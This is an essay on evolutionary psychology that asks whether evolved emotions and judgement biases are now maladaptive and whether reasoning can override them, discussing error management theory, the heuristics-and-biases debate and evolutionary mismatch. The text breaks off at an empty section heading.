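# Can Reason Override Evolved Emotions and Biases, and Are They Now Maladaptive?

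## What the question asks and what "maladaptive" can mean

Evolutionary psychology studies the human mind as a product of natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, its practitioners hold that much of human behaviour comes from internal mechanisms that helped earlier humans survive and reproduce. They count emotions such as anger and fear among these mechanisms, along with many habits of judgement. Most people now live in conditions very unlike those in which these mechanisms evolved. Tooby and Cosmides (2000), two founders of the field, contrast a social world of about 200 relatives and friends with a medium-sized city of 50,000 strangers. Psychologists, philosophers and biologists disagree about whether the old reactions still help people, and about how far people can override them by reasoning.

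A woman comments online about a local bus route, and a stranger she will never meet calls her an idiot. She gets angry, keeps rewriting her reply, and is still thinking about it at midnight. In a band of 200 people, the insult would have come from someone she would meet again, in front of others whose opinion mattered to her, so hitting back may well have helped her. It is hard to see what she gains from her anger online. Whether she can control the anger by reasoning is a separate question, since it could be useless but beyond her control, or useful but easy to control. In practice she needs to answer both questions, because there is little point in learning to suppress a reaction that still helps her.

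### Adaptations and merely useful traits

Biologists judge whether a trait is adaptive by its effect on fitness, which is success in leaving copies of one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry. W. D. Hamilton added relatives to the calculation in 1964. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) describes fitness as a person's own reproduction plus the effects of that person's actions on the reproduction of relatives, with each effect weighted by the degree of relatedness. Help for a relative can spread by natural selection when r × B > C, where r is the relatedness, B is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and C is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have an r of one half, so someone who forgoes one child so that a sister can raise three more increases their own fitness, because half of three is more than one. *The Past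 Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) points out that fitness in this sense is the expected result of a design, not a count of any one person's children, so sharp eyes are no less fit if lightning kills a sharp-eyed hunter at fifteen.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in the past, whatever it does now. Tooby and Cosmides defend this definition against biologists who want to explain behaviour by its present effect on reproduction. They argue that natural selection depends only on past effects, so present conditions cannot have produced a trait that people already had when they met those conditions.

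Their main example comes from the Israeli kibbutzim, where adults raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from infancy. The children grew up with little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to a mechanism that dampens attraction between people who lived closely together in their first years. For most of human history such people were usually siblings, and the mechanism prevented inbreeding. In the kibbutz it ruled out suitable partners, and the behaviour can be explained without assuming it had some hidden benefit there. Buss and colleagues give two plainer examples of an adaptation doing harm, the moth that flies into a candle and the hedgehog that rolls into a ball in front of a car.

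A trait can also be useful now without being an adaptation. Reading is one of the most useful skills a modern person has, but writing is far too recent for natural selection to have built a capacity for it, so people read with abilities that evolved for other purposes. Other traits are by-products, such as the whiteness of bones, which comes with the calcium that makes them strong. To show that a trait is an adaptation, a researcher has to argue that its parts fit an ancestral problem too closely to be explained by chance or as a side effect. This argument is probabilistic, and many claims about the evolved functions of particular emotions are still little more than hypotheses. An adaptation also only had to outperform the existing alternatives on average, not be the best conceivable design. Buss and colleagues list the compromises that result, such as hips that serve both running and childbirth.

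A trait's ancestral environment is the set of past conditions that selected for it. The technical name, "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", comes from John Bowlby's 1969 work, and Laland and Brown (2002) note in *Sense and Nonsense* that researchers generally took it to mean the Pleistocene, the world of Stone Age hunter-gatherers. Tooby and Cosmides define it more exactly, as a statistical composite of the features of past environments that bore on one particular adaptation, weighted by how often ancestors met each feature and how much it affected their fitness. In this sense it is not a place or a period, and it differs between adaptations such as the eye and language. For the kibbutz children, the relevant feature was that children who grew up together were usually siblings.

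Modern life is nothing like the Stone Age, but that does not show that any given reaction has gone wrong. A critic has to identify the regularity the reaction depended on and show that it no longer holds. For the online insult, that regularity might be that the person who insults you and the people watching will still be around tomorrow.

A bias is a systematic tendency in judgement or choice, and it may or may not be an error. McKay and Efferson, writing on the theory that selection favours the less harmful of two mistakes, separate biases in behaviour from biases in belief. A hiker who steps around every curved stick in case it is a snake is biased in behaviour, but may still believe, correctly, that nearly all of them are sticks. The hiker avoids them all because a detour takes almost no effort and a snakebite can do serious harm.

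### Harmful by what standard, and where

Psychologists often call a reaction maladaptive when they mean that it makes people unhappy, is socially inappropriate, or stops them adjusting to change. Buss and colleagues say this usage causes persistent confusion, because none of these standards measures fitness. Naming the standard each time avoids the confusion, and Sripada and Stich (2004) list several standards in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*.

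They begin by setting one family of standards aside. On what Samuels, Stich and Faucher (2003), in *Reason and Rationality*, call the Standard Picture, people reason well when they follow the rules of logic, probability theory and decision theory. Sripada and Stich prefer to judge a mechanism by its results, and they distinguish four kinds of result: true beliefs, the satisfaction of desires, well-being, and fitness. The first two have close relatives elsewhere in the literature. Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?* defines instrumental rationality as acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs, and epistemic rationality as holding beliefs that match the available evidence. (Matching the evidence is not quite the same as being right, since good evidence can mislead.)

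Results also depend on where the mechanism operates. Sripada and Stich allow three environments: the actual one, the one in which the mechanism evolved, and an idealised one that a theorist stipulates. Four results and three environments make twelve possible verdicts on a single mechanism, and much of the dispute over human irrationality comes from people giving different ones. In *Adaptive rationality*, Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009) conclude that the mind is "adaptively rational", meaning well designed for the recurrent problems of human ancestors. They acknowledge that such a mind may do badly at maximising money or happiness, at logic, or even at representing the truth, so evidence that anger at strangers makes people unhappy would not contradict their conclusion.

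Sripada and Stich choose fitness in the actual environment as their standard, partly because other writers on emotion had used it and partly because they want to rebut biologists who think maladaptive dispositions must be rare. The choice is awkward in practice because, as they concede, claims about reproductive success are notoriously hard to test. A phobia that keeps someone out of lifts and underground trains clearly makes their life much worse, but it is far less clear that it leaves them with fewer descendants. And most people who wonder whether their temper is maladaptive have their goals or well-being in mind rather than their reproductive success. Goals and well-being can also differ, since people sometimes want things that leave them no better off.

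The environment that shaped a reaction need not be very old either. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, in work that Sripada and Stich describe, arranged for a large man to bump into white male students in a hallway at the University of Michigan and call them an obscene name. Observers rated most of the students from the American South as more angry than amused, and most of the northerners as more amused than angry. In a second experiment, the researchers tested saliva before and after the insult and found that testosterone and cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose much more in the southerners. Nisbett and Cohen trace the difference to herding families who settled the South. Where animals are easy to steal and there are no police, a reputation for violence protects the herd. Those conditions have gone, but the readiness to take offence has lasted for generations. Sripada and Stich attribute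 it to culture rather than genetic adaptation, because herding is too recent. They also call it maladaptive, but the evidence for that is thinner, because the experiments measured anger and hormones and not whether the southerners were any worse off for them.

### The taste for sugar

Judgments of the taste for sugar can differ widely depending on what "maladaptive" means. Li, van Vugt and Colarelli (2018), in *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis*, describe the mechanism behind the taste as a simple rule to prefer and eat the sweetest things. For hunter-gatherers, those were foods like fruit, yams and honey, which supplied useful calories and nutrients. Today they are soft drinks and confectionery, which contain a great deal of sugar and little else, and the body's system for regulating blood sugar did not evolve to handle such quantities repeatedly. The rule has not changed, and it is a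 success if judged by fitness in the ancestral environment.

The effect on fitness in the actual environment is harder to judge. Li and colleagues say that eating a lot of processed sugar lowers fitness, and the link to diabetes makes that plausible. But much of the damage from diabetes occurs after people have had their children. Buss and colleagues say only that the taste for fat may no longer raise fitness in industrial societies. Both tastes seem likely to reduce fitness somewhat.

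Whether a sweet tooth is maladaptive by the standard of goals depends on the person's goal. It hinders someone who is trying to lose weight but helps a cyclist who has to keep eating through the last hour of a race. By the standard of well-being, the amount matters, because present pleasure has to be weighed against later illness. This standard can conflict with the first, since a man who wants a fourth doughnut more than anything gets what he wants by eating it and may be worse off. The standard of accuracy gives a mixed result. Sweetness was once a reliable sign of nourishing food and no longer is, yet hardly anyone who finishes a bag of sweets believes it was nourishing. Their behaviour is biased even though their belief is accurate, which suggests that more facts about sugar would do little to reduce the craving.

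In other cases, fitness and personal benefit conflict. In Li and colleagues' classification, contraception lowers the fitness of people who do not want children but gives them what they want. Nepotism at work can raise the fitness of a manager who hires a nephew, but they list it as undesirable. It mostly harms the better-qualified applicants and the firm, so calling it undesirable also requires deciding whose well-being counts.

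### Four things "overriding" can mean

Whether reasoning can overrule a reaction depends on what counts as overruling it. The woman with the phone has at least four options, and evidence that people can do one of them is not evidence that they can do the others.

She can stay angry and not act on it. Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studied facial expressions, saw something similar in Japanese subjects who watched unpleasant films with an authority figure in the room. According to Sripada and Stich, the subjects' faces began to show negative emotion, which they then covered with a polite smile. Subjects who watched alone did not hide their expressions. Those who smiled were following a rule about manners after the emotion had begun, and nothing in the result suggests that they found the films any less unpleasant.

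She can change the feeling by reinterpreting the situation, which psychologists call reappraisal. She might tell herself that the stranger is probably fourteen, or drunk, and would have insulted anybody. If this works, she has no anger left to hold back.

She can change a belief that contributes to her anger. Suppose she is angry largely because she wrongly thinks everyone who reads the exchange will take her silence for weakness. Cohen and his colleagues found signs of a similar mistake among southerners, who no longer thought a man less manly for letting an insult pass but expected other people to think so. If she discovers her mistake, she loses a reason to retaliate against this insult and later ones, whereas a reappraisal may reduce her anger at only one stranger.

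How much correcting a belief can change an emotion depends on how the emotion starts. Many researchers think that an appraisal usually comes first. Richard Lazarus proposed that the trigger for anger is "a demeaning offense against me and mine", and what people find demeaning depends on what they believe and value. But Joseph LeDoux has described a pathway that sets off some emotions without an appraisal, so there is none for a new belief to change. For example, someone may know that a lift is safe and still take the stairs out of fear.

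Or she can plan ahead so that the anger never arises, by turning off replies or leaving the phone in another room. Strictly, override means that deliberate thought stops or replaces an automatic response, and here there is no response to stop. A sensible person might also plan this way because she has concluded that deliberate thought won't stop the anger once it starts.

Researchers who test whether people can change in any of these ways usually report an effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If d is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person scores higher than about 69 per cent of untrained people.

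Two of the four competing views are mainly about whether evolved reactions still serve people, and the other two are about what reasoning can do. Haselton and colleagues argue that most apparent biases are either good design or products of the way psychologists test for them. Li and colleagues argue that many mechanisms now misfire because their inputs or consequences have changed. In *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, Over and Evans (2001) summarise the position of Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who tie slow, deliberate thinking to norms of rationality rather than evolutionary ends, which leaves room for people to overrule their evolved aims. The fourth view is that reasoning depends on emotion and mostly serves it, which is supported by Antonio Damasio's finding that decisions go badly when the emotional systems fail.

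## The case that evolved biases are good design

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began posing questions about probability that people got wrong. They attributed the mistakes to heuristics, mental shortcuts that often give a reasonable answer and sometimes a badly wrong one, and their work grew into a research programme known as "heuristics and biases". Other psychologists added so many errors to the list that a reader of the journals could easily conclude, in the words of Haselton and colleagues, that the human mind is "woefully muddled".

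Haselton and colleagues find this hard to believe of a species that manages to live in so many different environments. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, add a comparison with bumblebees, which follow some of the rules of probability when they forage, and do so with nervous systems far simpler than ours. It would be strange if people were incapable of something a bee can do. (A bee never has to read a word problem, which turns out to matter.)

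Haselton and colleagues offer three explanations of apparent biases. Some come from shortcuts that work well in the right environment. Some come from mechanisms that often make a less harmful mistake to avoid a more harmful one. Others are artefacts of the experiment. More than one explanation can apply to the same bias. Haselton and colleagues also allow for real flaws in the mind, like the blind spot that the backwards retina leaves in each eye, but they expect these to be rare or minor.

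### Shortcuts that suit their surroundings

When asked whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people, most German students correctly choose San Diego, the city they know better. American students are more likely to get it wrong, although they know more about both cities. Gerd Gigerenzer, who has led much of the research on such shortcuts, and Daniel Goldstein call the Germans' method the recognition heuristic. When people using it recognise only one of two things, they guess that it is the larger.

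A made-up example shows how ignorance can help. Suppose a student who has heard of only five out of ten cities is asked which city is larger in each of the 45 possible pairs. She recognises one city in 25 of the pairs, both in ten and neither in ten. If the familiar city is larger 80 per cent of the time, she gets 20 of the 25 right by choosing it. If her other knowledge is right 60 per cent of the time, she gets six right of the ten pairs in which she knows both cities. She guesses on the last ten and gets five right, for a total of 31. A student with the same general knowledge who has heard of all ten cities can't use recognition, and gets 27 right.

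The rule works because people talk more about big cities than small ones. It would be useless for guessing which city is wetter. This fit between a simple rule and its environment is called ecological rationality, and on this view a shortcut can only be judged in a particular environment. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014) criticise the wider argument in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, but even they report that a rule which decides on the first useful clue and ignores the rest has beaten multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. A complicated formula has more room than a simple one to fit accidents in the data that won't happen again. They also point out that the fit can easily break down, since a company can buy recognition through advertising without making a better product.

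Sometimes a bias has to be judged against a past environment. Gamblers and sports fans tend to expect streaks in events that are independent of one another, and psychologists usually treat this as a misunderstanding of chance. Haselton and colleagues describe an experiment in which Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett had American undergraduates and Shuar people, who hunt and garden in South America, look for fruit and other things in a computer game that placed everything at random. Both groups expected streaks in everything, including coin tosses, though only the Americans expected them less with coin tosses than with the rest. Wilke and Barrett conclude that people assume clumping by default because plants, animals and even weather come in clumps, and that only long experience with things like coins weakens the assumption.

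This kind of argument risks being impossible to disprove, because people can attribute a rule that works to good design for the present and a rule that fails to good design for the past. The problem is smaller in the streak case, because ecologists have measured how wild species are distributed and found that they usually clump. Explanations that rely on a past nobody can check deserve less confidence.

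### The cheaper mistake

A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is working as designed, because the manufacturer set it to give many false alarms rather than miss one fire. Haselton and Buss argue that natural selection has set many human reactions in the same way, an idea they call error management theory.

Suppose that a rustle in the grass is a snake with probability p. Jumping back when there is no snake is a false alarm and costs F. Standing still when there is a snake is a miss and costs M. (Both are extra costs, over and above what the right choice would have cost.) Someone who jumps pays F whenever there is no snake, so jumping costs (1 − p) × F on average. Standing still costs p × M on average. Jumping is therefore the better policy when

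p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F/(F + M).

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed snake does 99, it is better to jump at anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being a snake. Suppose five out of a hundred rustles are snakes. Someone who jumps every time makes 95 mistakes, which do 95 units of harm, while someone who never jumps makes five, which do 495. The person who always jumps is wrong nineteen times as often but suffers about a fifth of the harm.

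Suppose the loss from a miss now falls to 4, perhaps because there is a hospital nearby. The threshold rises to 1/5, or 20 per cent. With the same five snakes, the person who never jumps now loses 20, while the person who always jumps still loses 95. The jumping mechanism still works, but a setting that used to prevent large losses now wastes effort whenever the chance of a snake is between 1 and 20 per cent. Above 20 per cent, jumping is still right.

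Even a moderate difference in how harmful the two mistakes are can produce a strong bias. The threshold is 50 per cent when they are equally harmful, 20 per cent when a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, and 10 per cent when it is nine times as harmful. Raising the ratio from nine to 99 lowers the threshold by only nine more percentage points. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) prove the same pattern for a more general model in which people sometimes choose at random.

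Haselton and Buss expect biases of this kind where people had to judge under uncertainty, where the judgement repeatedly affected fitness in the past, and where one mistake was more harmful than the other. Several findings fit this prediction. Listeners judge a tone that is getting louder to be changing faster than one that is getting quieter, which would give them extra time to avoid something approaching. People in an experiment overestimated how often electric shocks accompanied snakes or spiders, but not flowers or even electrical outlets, which are a much more likely source of shocks. This suggests that the bias reflects past dangers rather than present ones.

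In the best-known example, Haselton and Buss argue that a man who missed a woman's interest lost a chance to reproduce, while a man who imagined it lost only some time and dignity. In many studies, men do rate a woman's sexual interest higher than she does herself and higher than other women watching do, but they don't make this mistake when judging their sisters. The theory also predicts that women will underestimate men's commitment, because trusting a man who then left could mean raising a child alone. Women did think that signs of commitment, such as expensive presents, meant less than men said they did.

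The theory is easy to abuse, since almost any bias looks sensible if we assume that the opposite mistake used to do more harm, and nobody can go back and measure that harm. It is more impressive when researchers predict the direction of a bias beforehand, as Haselton and Buss did with women's scepticism, though they and others have tested that prediction much less than the one about men. The evidence about men isn't unanimous either. One study found that men were bad at telling friendliness from sexual interest but didn't lean either way, a result Haselton and colleagues dismiss as an anomaly. Other findings could have a simpler explanation. When Joshua Duntley and Buss asked people about killing for a million dollars, respondents put their own chance of doing it at 10 per cent and their chance of being the victim, if someone else got the offer, at 80 per cent. The gap might reflect caution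 about other people's intentions, or just reluctance to describe oneself as a potential murderer.

### Mistakes that come from the experiment

One person in a thousand has a certain disease, and a test for it wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? When researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School this question in 1978, 45 per cent answered 95 per cent. Only 18 per cent gave the right answer, about 2 per cent. In a group of a thousand, the one sick person tests positive and so do about 50 healthy people, so about 1 in 51 people who test positive has the disease. Those who answered 95 per cent had ignored the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

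Cosmides and Tooby (1996) suspected that the wording was at fault. In their example, an ancestral hunter would never have come across a probability of 0.25, but might well have remembered that five of the last twenty hunts in the north canyon had succeeded. Unlike the probability, the count shows how much experience lies behind it, is easily updated to five out of twenty-one after a failed hunt, and can be sorted again by season if winter turns out to be different. A mind built to work with counts might fail on percentages just as an ordinary calculator, which reads "10" as ten rather than two, fails on binary numbers.

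They tested this on Stanford students, with 25 in each group and no time limit. With the original wording, 12 per cent got the right answer and 56 per cent answered "95 per cent". Other groups read that 1 out of every 1,000 Americans has the disease and that 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive, and were asked how many of those who test positive in a random sample would actually be ill. Two of these groups also saw the rates as percentages, and 56 per cent of one and 64 per cent of the other got it right (60 per cent overall). In the two groups that saw only counts, 72 and 80 per cent did (76 per cent overall).

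The jump from 12 to 76 per cent overstates the effect of using counts, because the new version also explains what a false positive is, says that the test never misses a case, and makes clear that the sample is random. In later experiments, Cosmides and Tooby found that clarifying the question without using counts did not raise performance to the same level. When they varied the features separately, asking for the answer as a count made the most difference, closely followed by giving the information as counts. The cleanest comparison in the earlier experiments is between the versions that differed only in whether they included percentages. The difference is 16 points, which is statistically significant only on a one-sided test with 50 students in each group.

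Later work has mostly confirmed that counts help, though often by less. In a larger study by Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, people given counts got the answer exactly right about half the time. Counts also help with Kahneman and Tversky's best-known problem. It describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Haselton and Buss cite figures in which 82 to 88 per cent of people ranked the second as more probable. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When people were asked how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, 20 per cent made the mistake. But Boudry and colleagues note that in other experiments people have sometimes made the error even with counts.

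Researchers still disagree about why counts help. Counts make the arithmetic easier, since the solver only has to compare 1 with 51 instead of multiplying each percentage by the size of its group. They also make it easier to see that the sick people who test positive are only some of those who test positive. Kahneman and Tversky explained the advantage of frequencies by cues like this, and had noticed it before Cosmides and Tooby, according to Navarrete and Mandel's *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2016). Haselton and Buss reply that in one experiment on the Linda problem, the improvement did not depend on such cues. Still, simpler arithmetic would help any mind, whatever its evolutionary history, and a printed "1 out of every 1,000" is very different from anything a hunter would have counted. The experiments are a good reason to present medical risks to patients as counts, but weaker evidence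 for an evolved counting mechanism.

The subject of a problem can matter as much as its format. Fewer than a quarter of people correctly test an abstract rule of the form "if p then q" by looking for a case of p without q. About three quarters do so when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must give something in return and the task is to catch cheats. Haselton and colleagues infer from this that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats rather than a general grasp of logic.

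Haselton and colleagues also think that researchers sometimes judge choices by the wrong standard. Economists may call it irrational to prefer $10 today to $12 tomorrow, but an animal that waits for a larger reward may die before it arrives. Some parasitic wasps lay their eggs on poor sites when falling air pressure signals a storm, but wait for better sites in fine weather. Haselton and colleagues admit that this does not explain why someone would take $10 now over $11 tomorrow yet prefer $11 in 366 days to $10 in 365, since the extra wait is one day in both cases. They suggest that one system in the brain handles immediate rewards and another handles distant ones, which may be right but does not show that the combination is well designed.

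### Whether caution needs a false belief

In the snake calculation, the losses F and M set the threshold for jumping but don't affect p, the chance that there is a snake. A person who correctly believes the chance is 5 per cent will already jump if the threshold is 1 per cent, so they gain nothing by believing the chance is 50 per cent.

McKay and Efferson object to error management theory. They accept that when one kind of error is much worse than another, selection favours biased behaviour, but they argue that this does not by itself show that selection favours biased beliefs. They illustrate the difference with George Clooney in a bar. Suppose a missed opportunity would be so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman who has at least a 1 per cent chance of being interested. If he knows that 2 per cent of women are interested, he will approach all of them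 and get slapped 98 per cent of the time. His beliefs are accurate, even though an onlooker might think him deluded. McKay and Efferson add that the point about behaviour is not new, because it already follows from expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. The claim about beliefs would be new. Even with an approaching object, it is better to know exactly when it will arrive and get out of the way early than to misjudge its arrival.

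McKay and Efferson themselves suggest one of several possible replies in defence of biased belief. The brain tissue needed to work out every probability correctly may take too many resources to build and run, so selection might favour a cruder mechanism that leans towards the safer mistake. Nobody has shown that such a limit exists in the cases that matter. McKay and Efferson note that another version of this reply, in which a single general-purpose mind has to trade accuracy in one area against accuracy in another, is hard to reconcile with the usual view in evolutionary psychology that the mind consists of many specialised parts.

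Another reply is that beliefs affect how other people treat the believer, as well as guiding the believer's own choices. Haselton and colleagues quote Steven Pinker's point that people gain or lose allies because of what they believe. A man who sincerely thinks his partner is irreplaceable may well treat her better, and be more convincing, than one who has calculated that he would benefit from acting as if she were. This reply avoids the objection because the belief itself brings the benefit. It works for beliefs about oneself, one's partner and one's friends, but not for beliefs about snakes, which don't respond to a person's sincerity.

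Defenders can also point to evidence about beliefs themselves. In the courtship studies, hidden observers with nothing to gain or lose watched a man and a woman talk, and male observers saw more sexual interest in the woman than female observers did. McKay and Efferson accept that this looks like a difference in belief, but add that men and women may have had different experiences, so each group could be judging reasonably from what it has seen. They are less convinced by the game in which people expected streaks. Because the computer placed everything at random, every way of guessing paid equally well, and a player who knew this could have guessed in streaks without earning less. They propose a better test, in which players know that there will be exactly 50 hits and 50 misses. After two hits, the chance of a third is 48 in 98, so anyone who keeps betting on the streak should lose money.

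How someone can change a reaction depends on which kind of bias is behind it. A man who avoids dogs even though he knows very few bite has no false belief to correct. He would have to change how much he minds being bitten or missing the park.

### Good design and the person who relies on it

Boudry and colleagues question whether having a well-designed mechanism makes a person rational, as defenders of evolved biases often conclude. Their example is a fielder, who catches a high ball by running at whatever speed keeps it at a constant angle in his view. He usually has no idea that he is doing this, and dogs do it too. Some cicadas emerge every 17 years, which makes it hard for predators with shorter cycles to keep pace with them, but nobody concludes that cicadas understand prime numbers. Likewise, people deserve no credit for a shortcut that works for reasons they know nothing about.

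Boudry and colleagues don't think that a bias's usefulness to our ancestors makes the beliefs it produces rational. A driver who puts on a seat belt and a man who crosses the road to avoid a black cat both take an easy precaution against something unlikely. The driver knows that a crash is improbable but thinks the belt is worth the trouble, which is rational. The man believes that the cat will bring him bad luck. A readiness to see causes everywhere may have served his ancestors well, because overlooking a real cause was worse than imagining a false one, but his belief about the cat is still false.

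Their hardest case is the gambler who thinks a number is due because it has not come up for a while. Pinker has defended this way of thinking by arguing that many things in nature do work like that, so after five days of rain a dry spell really may be on its way. Boudry and colleagues agree that the habit may have been useful, but answer that it is a fallacy in a world with casinos. A gambler who has inspected the wheel and taken a statistics course has all the information he needs to see that past spins don't affect the next one. Some experienced players still feel that a number is due but ignore the feeling.

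Haselton and colleagues could answer that they never claimed otherwise, since they call the mind only "adaptively rational". But they also write that the mind, seen in this way, appears "reasonable, even rational", which a reader could easily take as a compliment to people. Boudry and colleagues are right to separate how well the mind is designed from how rational a person is. They accept that, by their own standard, someone on automatic pilot is neither rational nor irrational. So the woman who read a stranger's insult on her phone was not being irrational when she flushed with anger. She might be irrational by midnight if she was still writing a reply after working out that it would gain her nothing.

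Boudry and colleagues accept some defences that appeal to real life. People who get the Linda problem wrong may have taken "probable" to mean "plausible", which is reasonable because the description of Linda's character would otherwise be irrelevant. If so, they gave a sensible answer to a different question, and we can defend them without appealing to evolution.

### How far the two camps disagree

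Samuels, Stich and Bishop argue in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that evolutionary psychologists and heuristics and biases researchers hardly disagree about how rational people are, once each side's exaggerations are set aside. Kahneman and Tversky's evidence shows that people often misjudge probabilities and that mental shortcuts explain many of the mistakes. The evolutionary psychologists' evidence shows that people often judge well, and may show that evolved mechanisms explain many of the successes. These findings are compatible, but the two sides conflict when one writes as if people had only faulty shortcuts, or the other writes as if worries about irrationality were baseless.

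To check whether any dispute remains, Samuels and colleagues go through the possible standards for judging people's answers or the mechanisms behind them. These are the rules of logic and probability, accuracy in the present environment, accuracy on the kind of information a mechanism evolved to handle, and, for mechanisms only, whether they do as well as their limits allow. In each case they find that neither side denies what the other has shown. They also argue against the more optimistic evolutionary psychologists, pointing out that Gigerenzer and his colleagues teach doctors to turn percentages into counts so that they will make better diagnoses. Such teaching can only improve a doctor's reasoning if it was flawed before.

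This argument is convincing for the disease problem. Cosmides and Tooby score answers by the same rules of probability as Kahneman and Tversky, and most of the students they tested failed the original version by those rules. Clarifying the question did not fix this, so most of the failures were probably real errors. The argument is weaker for the Linda problem. If people misunderstood "probable", the version with counts clarified the question rather than improving their reasoning. Higher scores after rewording can have either cause, and it takes further experiments to find out which.

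Samuels and colleagues also reconcile the two sides partly by adding "some" and "many" to their claims. This is fair, since both sides do qualify their claims when they are careful, but "many judgements are wrong" can hardly conflict with "many judgements are right". The two sides can still disagree about how many judgements are wrong and how much the mistakes matter. Haselton and colleagues hold that real flaws are rare or minor and that some of the most famous biases may be artefacts, while Kahneman and Tversky wrote of "severe and systematic errors". Experiments like those on Linda and the disease test cannot settle this, because researchers chose the problems to bring out errors or to make them disappear, so the results don't show how often people meet such problems in ordinary life.

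Samuels and colleagues do think some disputes are real, including one about what probability means. Gigerenzer has argued that on a strict view probabilities apply only to classes of events, so no answer about Linda alone could break the rules of probability. Samuels and colleagues reply that the right response to the question would then be "Huh?", not a number. Standards of good reasoning are also less settled than their survey suggests. Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, point out that psychologists took their first standards from mathematicians, scientists, economists and philosophers, and ask which standards suit an animal whose mind natural selection designed. The standard is simpler for a patient with a positive test result, because she needs to know whether she is ill.

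## The case that evolved mechanisms misfire in modern conditions

A mechanism can suit the conditions in which it evolved and still do harm in others. According to the mismatch hypothesis, evolved mechanisms now often harm people because their surroundings have changed faster than natural selection can adapt them. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) dates farming to about 12,000 years ago, industry to about 250 and information technology to about 50. If a generation lasts 25 years, natural selection has had about 480 generations to adapt people to farming, ten to industry and two to information technology.

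According to Li and colleagues, evolved mechanisms misfire because either the cues they respond to or the consequences of the behaviour they produce have changed. Yong and colleagues distinguish three forms of mismatch, in which a cue has become stronger, become weaker or been replaced by something else.

### Three forms of mismatch

Two biologists in Australia, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, noticed male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, so they set out four more bottles on open ground. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), beetles found two of them within 30 minutes. In all, six males mounted the bottles, and each stayed until the researchers removed it. Another male clung to its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

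Male jewel beetles that try to mate with bottles are the usual example of a response to a cue that has become too strong. Gwynne and Rentz suspected that the shine of the glass resembled the wing cases of a large female. Franklin, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beetle gloss is a cue of conspecifics, but only in sunny conditions*, tested the effect of gloss on a different jewel beetle. On sunny days a glossy blue trap had a 51 per cent chance of catching a male, compared with 14 per cent for a matt one, while on cloudy days gloss made no detectable difference. Glossy model beetles also attracted more visitors than matt ones, but the visitors were no more likely to try to mate with them. If the bottle beetles are similar, the shine attracts them and something else, perhaps the colour, makes them try to mate. The males are clearly wasting their time, though *How urbanization affects sexual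 communication* says only that bottles might reduce the breeding success of the whole population.

Li and colleagues suggest that photographs of attractive people affect humans in a similar way. In experiments from the 1990s, looking at ten photographs of attractive women made men feel less committed to their partners and made women rate themselves as less desirable. In a small band, anyone who saw ten such women in an afternoon would have had more possible partners, or more rivals, than usual. Li and colleagues predict that years of exposure will make relationships less stable, but an effect measured right after viewing is weak evidence for that. Cues can also become too weak. Frogs in city wetlands hear sparser choruses than frogs in natural ponds, and breed less.

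The moth at the lamp is the standard example of a replaced cue. *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024) explains the behaviour by insects' habit of keeping their backs to the brightest area, whereas the traditional explanation is that moths steer by the moon and mistake the lamp for it. For as long as insects have flown, the sky has been brighter than the ground, even at night, so this habit keeps them the right way up. A lamp to one side makes an insect bank and circle, and a lamp underneath can flip it over so that it crashes. The researchers filmed insects around lamps in the field and tracked moths and dragonflies with motion capture in the laboratory. The insects mostly flew at right angles to the lamp, with their backs tilted towards it, rather than heading for it. When the researchers shone an ultraviolet bulb up at a white sheet, so that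 light came down from a broad area as it does from the sky, insects flew normally underneath.

The lamp replaces the sky, which insects use for balance. The idea that insects mistake lamps for the moon was right that the lamp replaces a natural cue but wrong about which cue and how insects use it, and nobody could tell until cameras could follow small insects in the dark. Explanations of human mismatches can go wrong in the same way. Children who spend more time outdoors are less likely to become short-sighted. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of moving things that children look at outdoors, while Yong and colleagues put more emphasis on daylight, which releases a chemical in the eye that stops it growing too long. Reading in the garden should protect a child's eyes if daylight is what matters, but not if the problem is looking at a page.

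Li and colleagues' example of a replaced cue in human psychology is internet pornography, which causes sexual arousal when no partner is there. The mechanism is responding to a substitute, but whether this does any harm depends on whether the person would otherwise have found a partner or paid more attention to the one they have.

In the third form, the response is normal but its consequences have changed. Migrating thrushes follow their usual flight behaviour and hit windows. Li and colleagues think something similar happens when people choose leaders. Leaders in the past often had to hunt, fight and move the group, so it made sense to follow strong men. People still tend to favour tall, strong men as leaders, though not always, and height does not help anyone run an insurance company. The claim that such choices harm organisations is still mostly a prediction. Li and colleagues acknowledge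 that the categories overlap. A thrush that mistakes a window for open air could equally be classed as responding to a false cue.

### Hardship and competition

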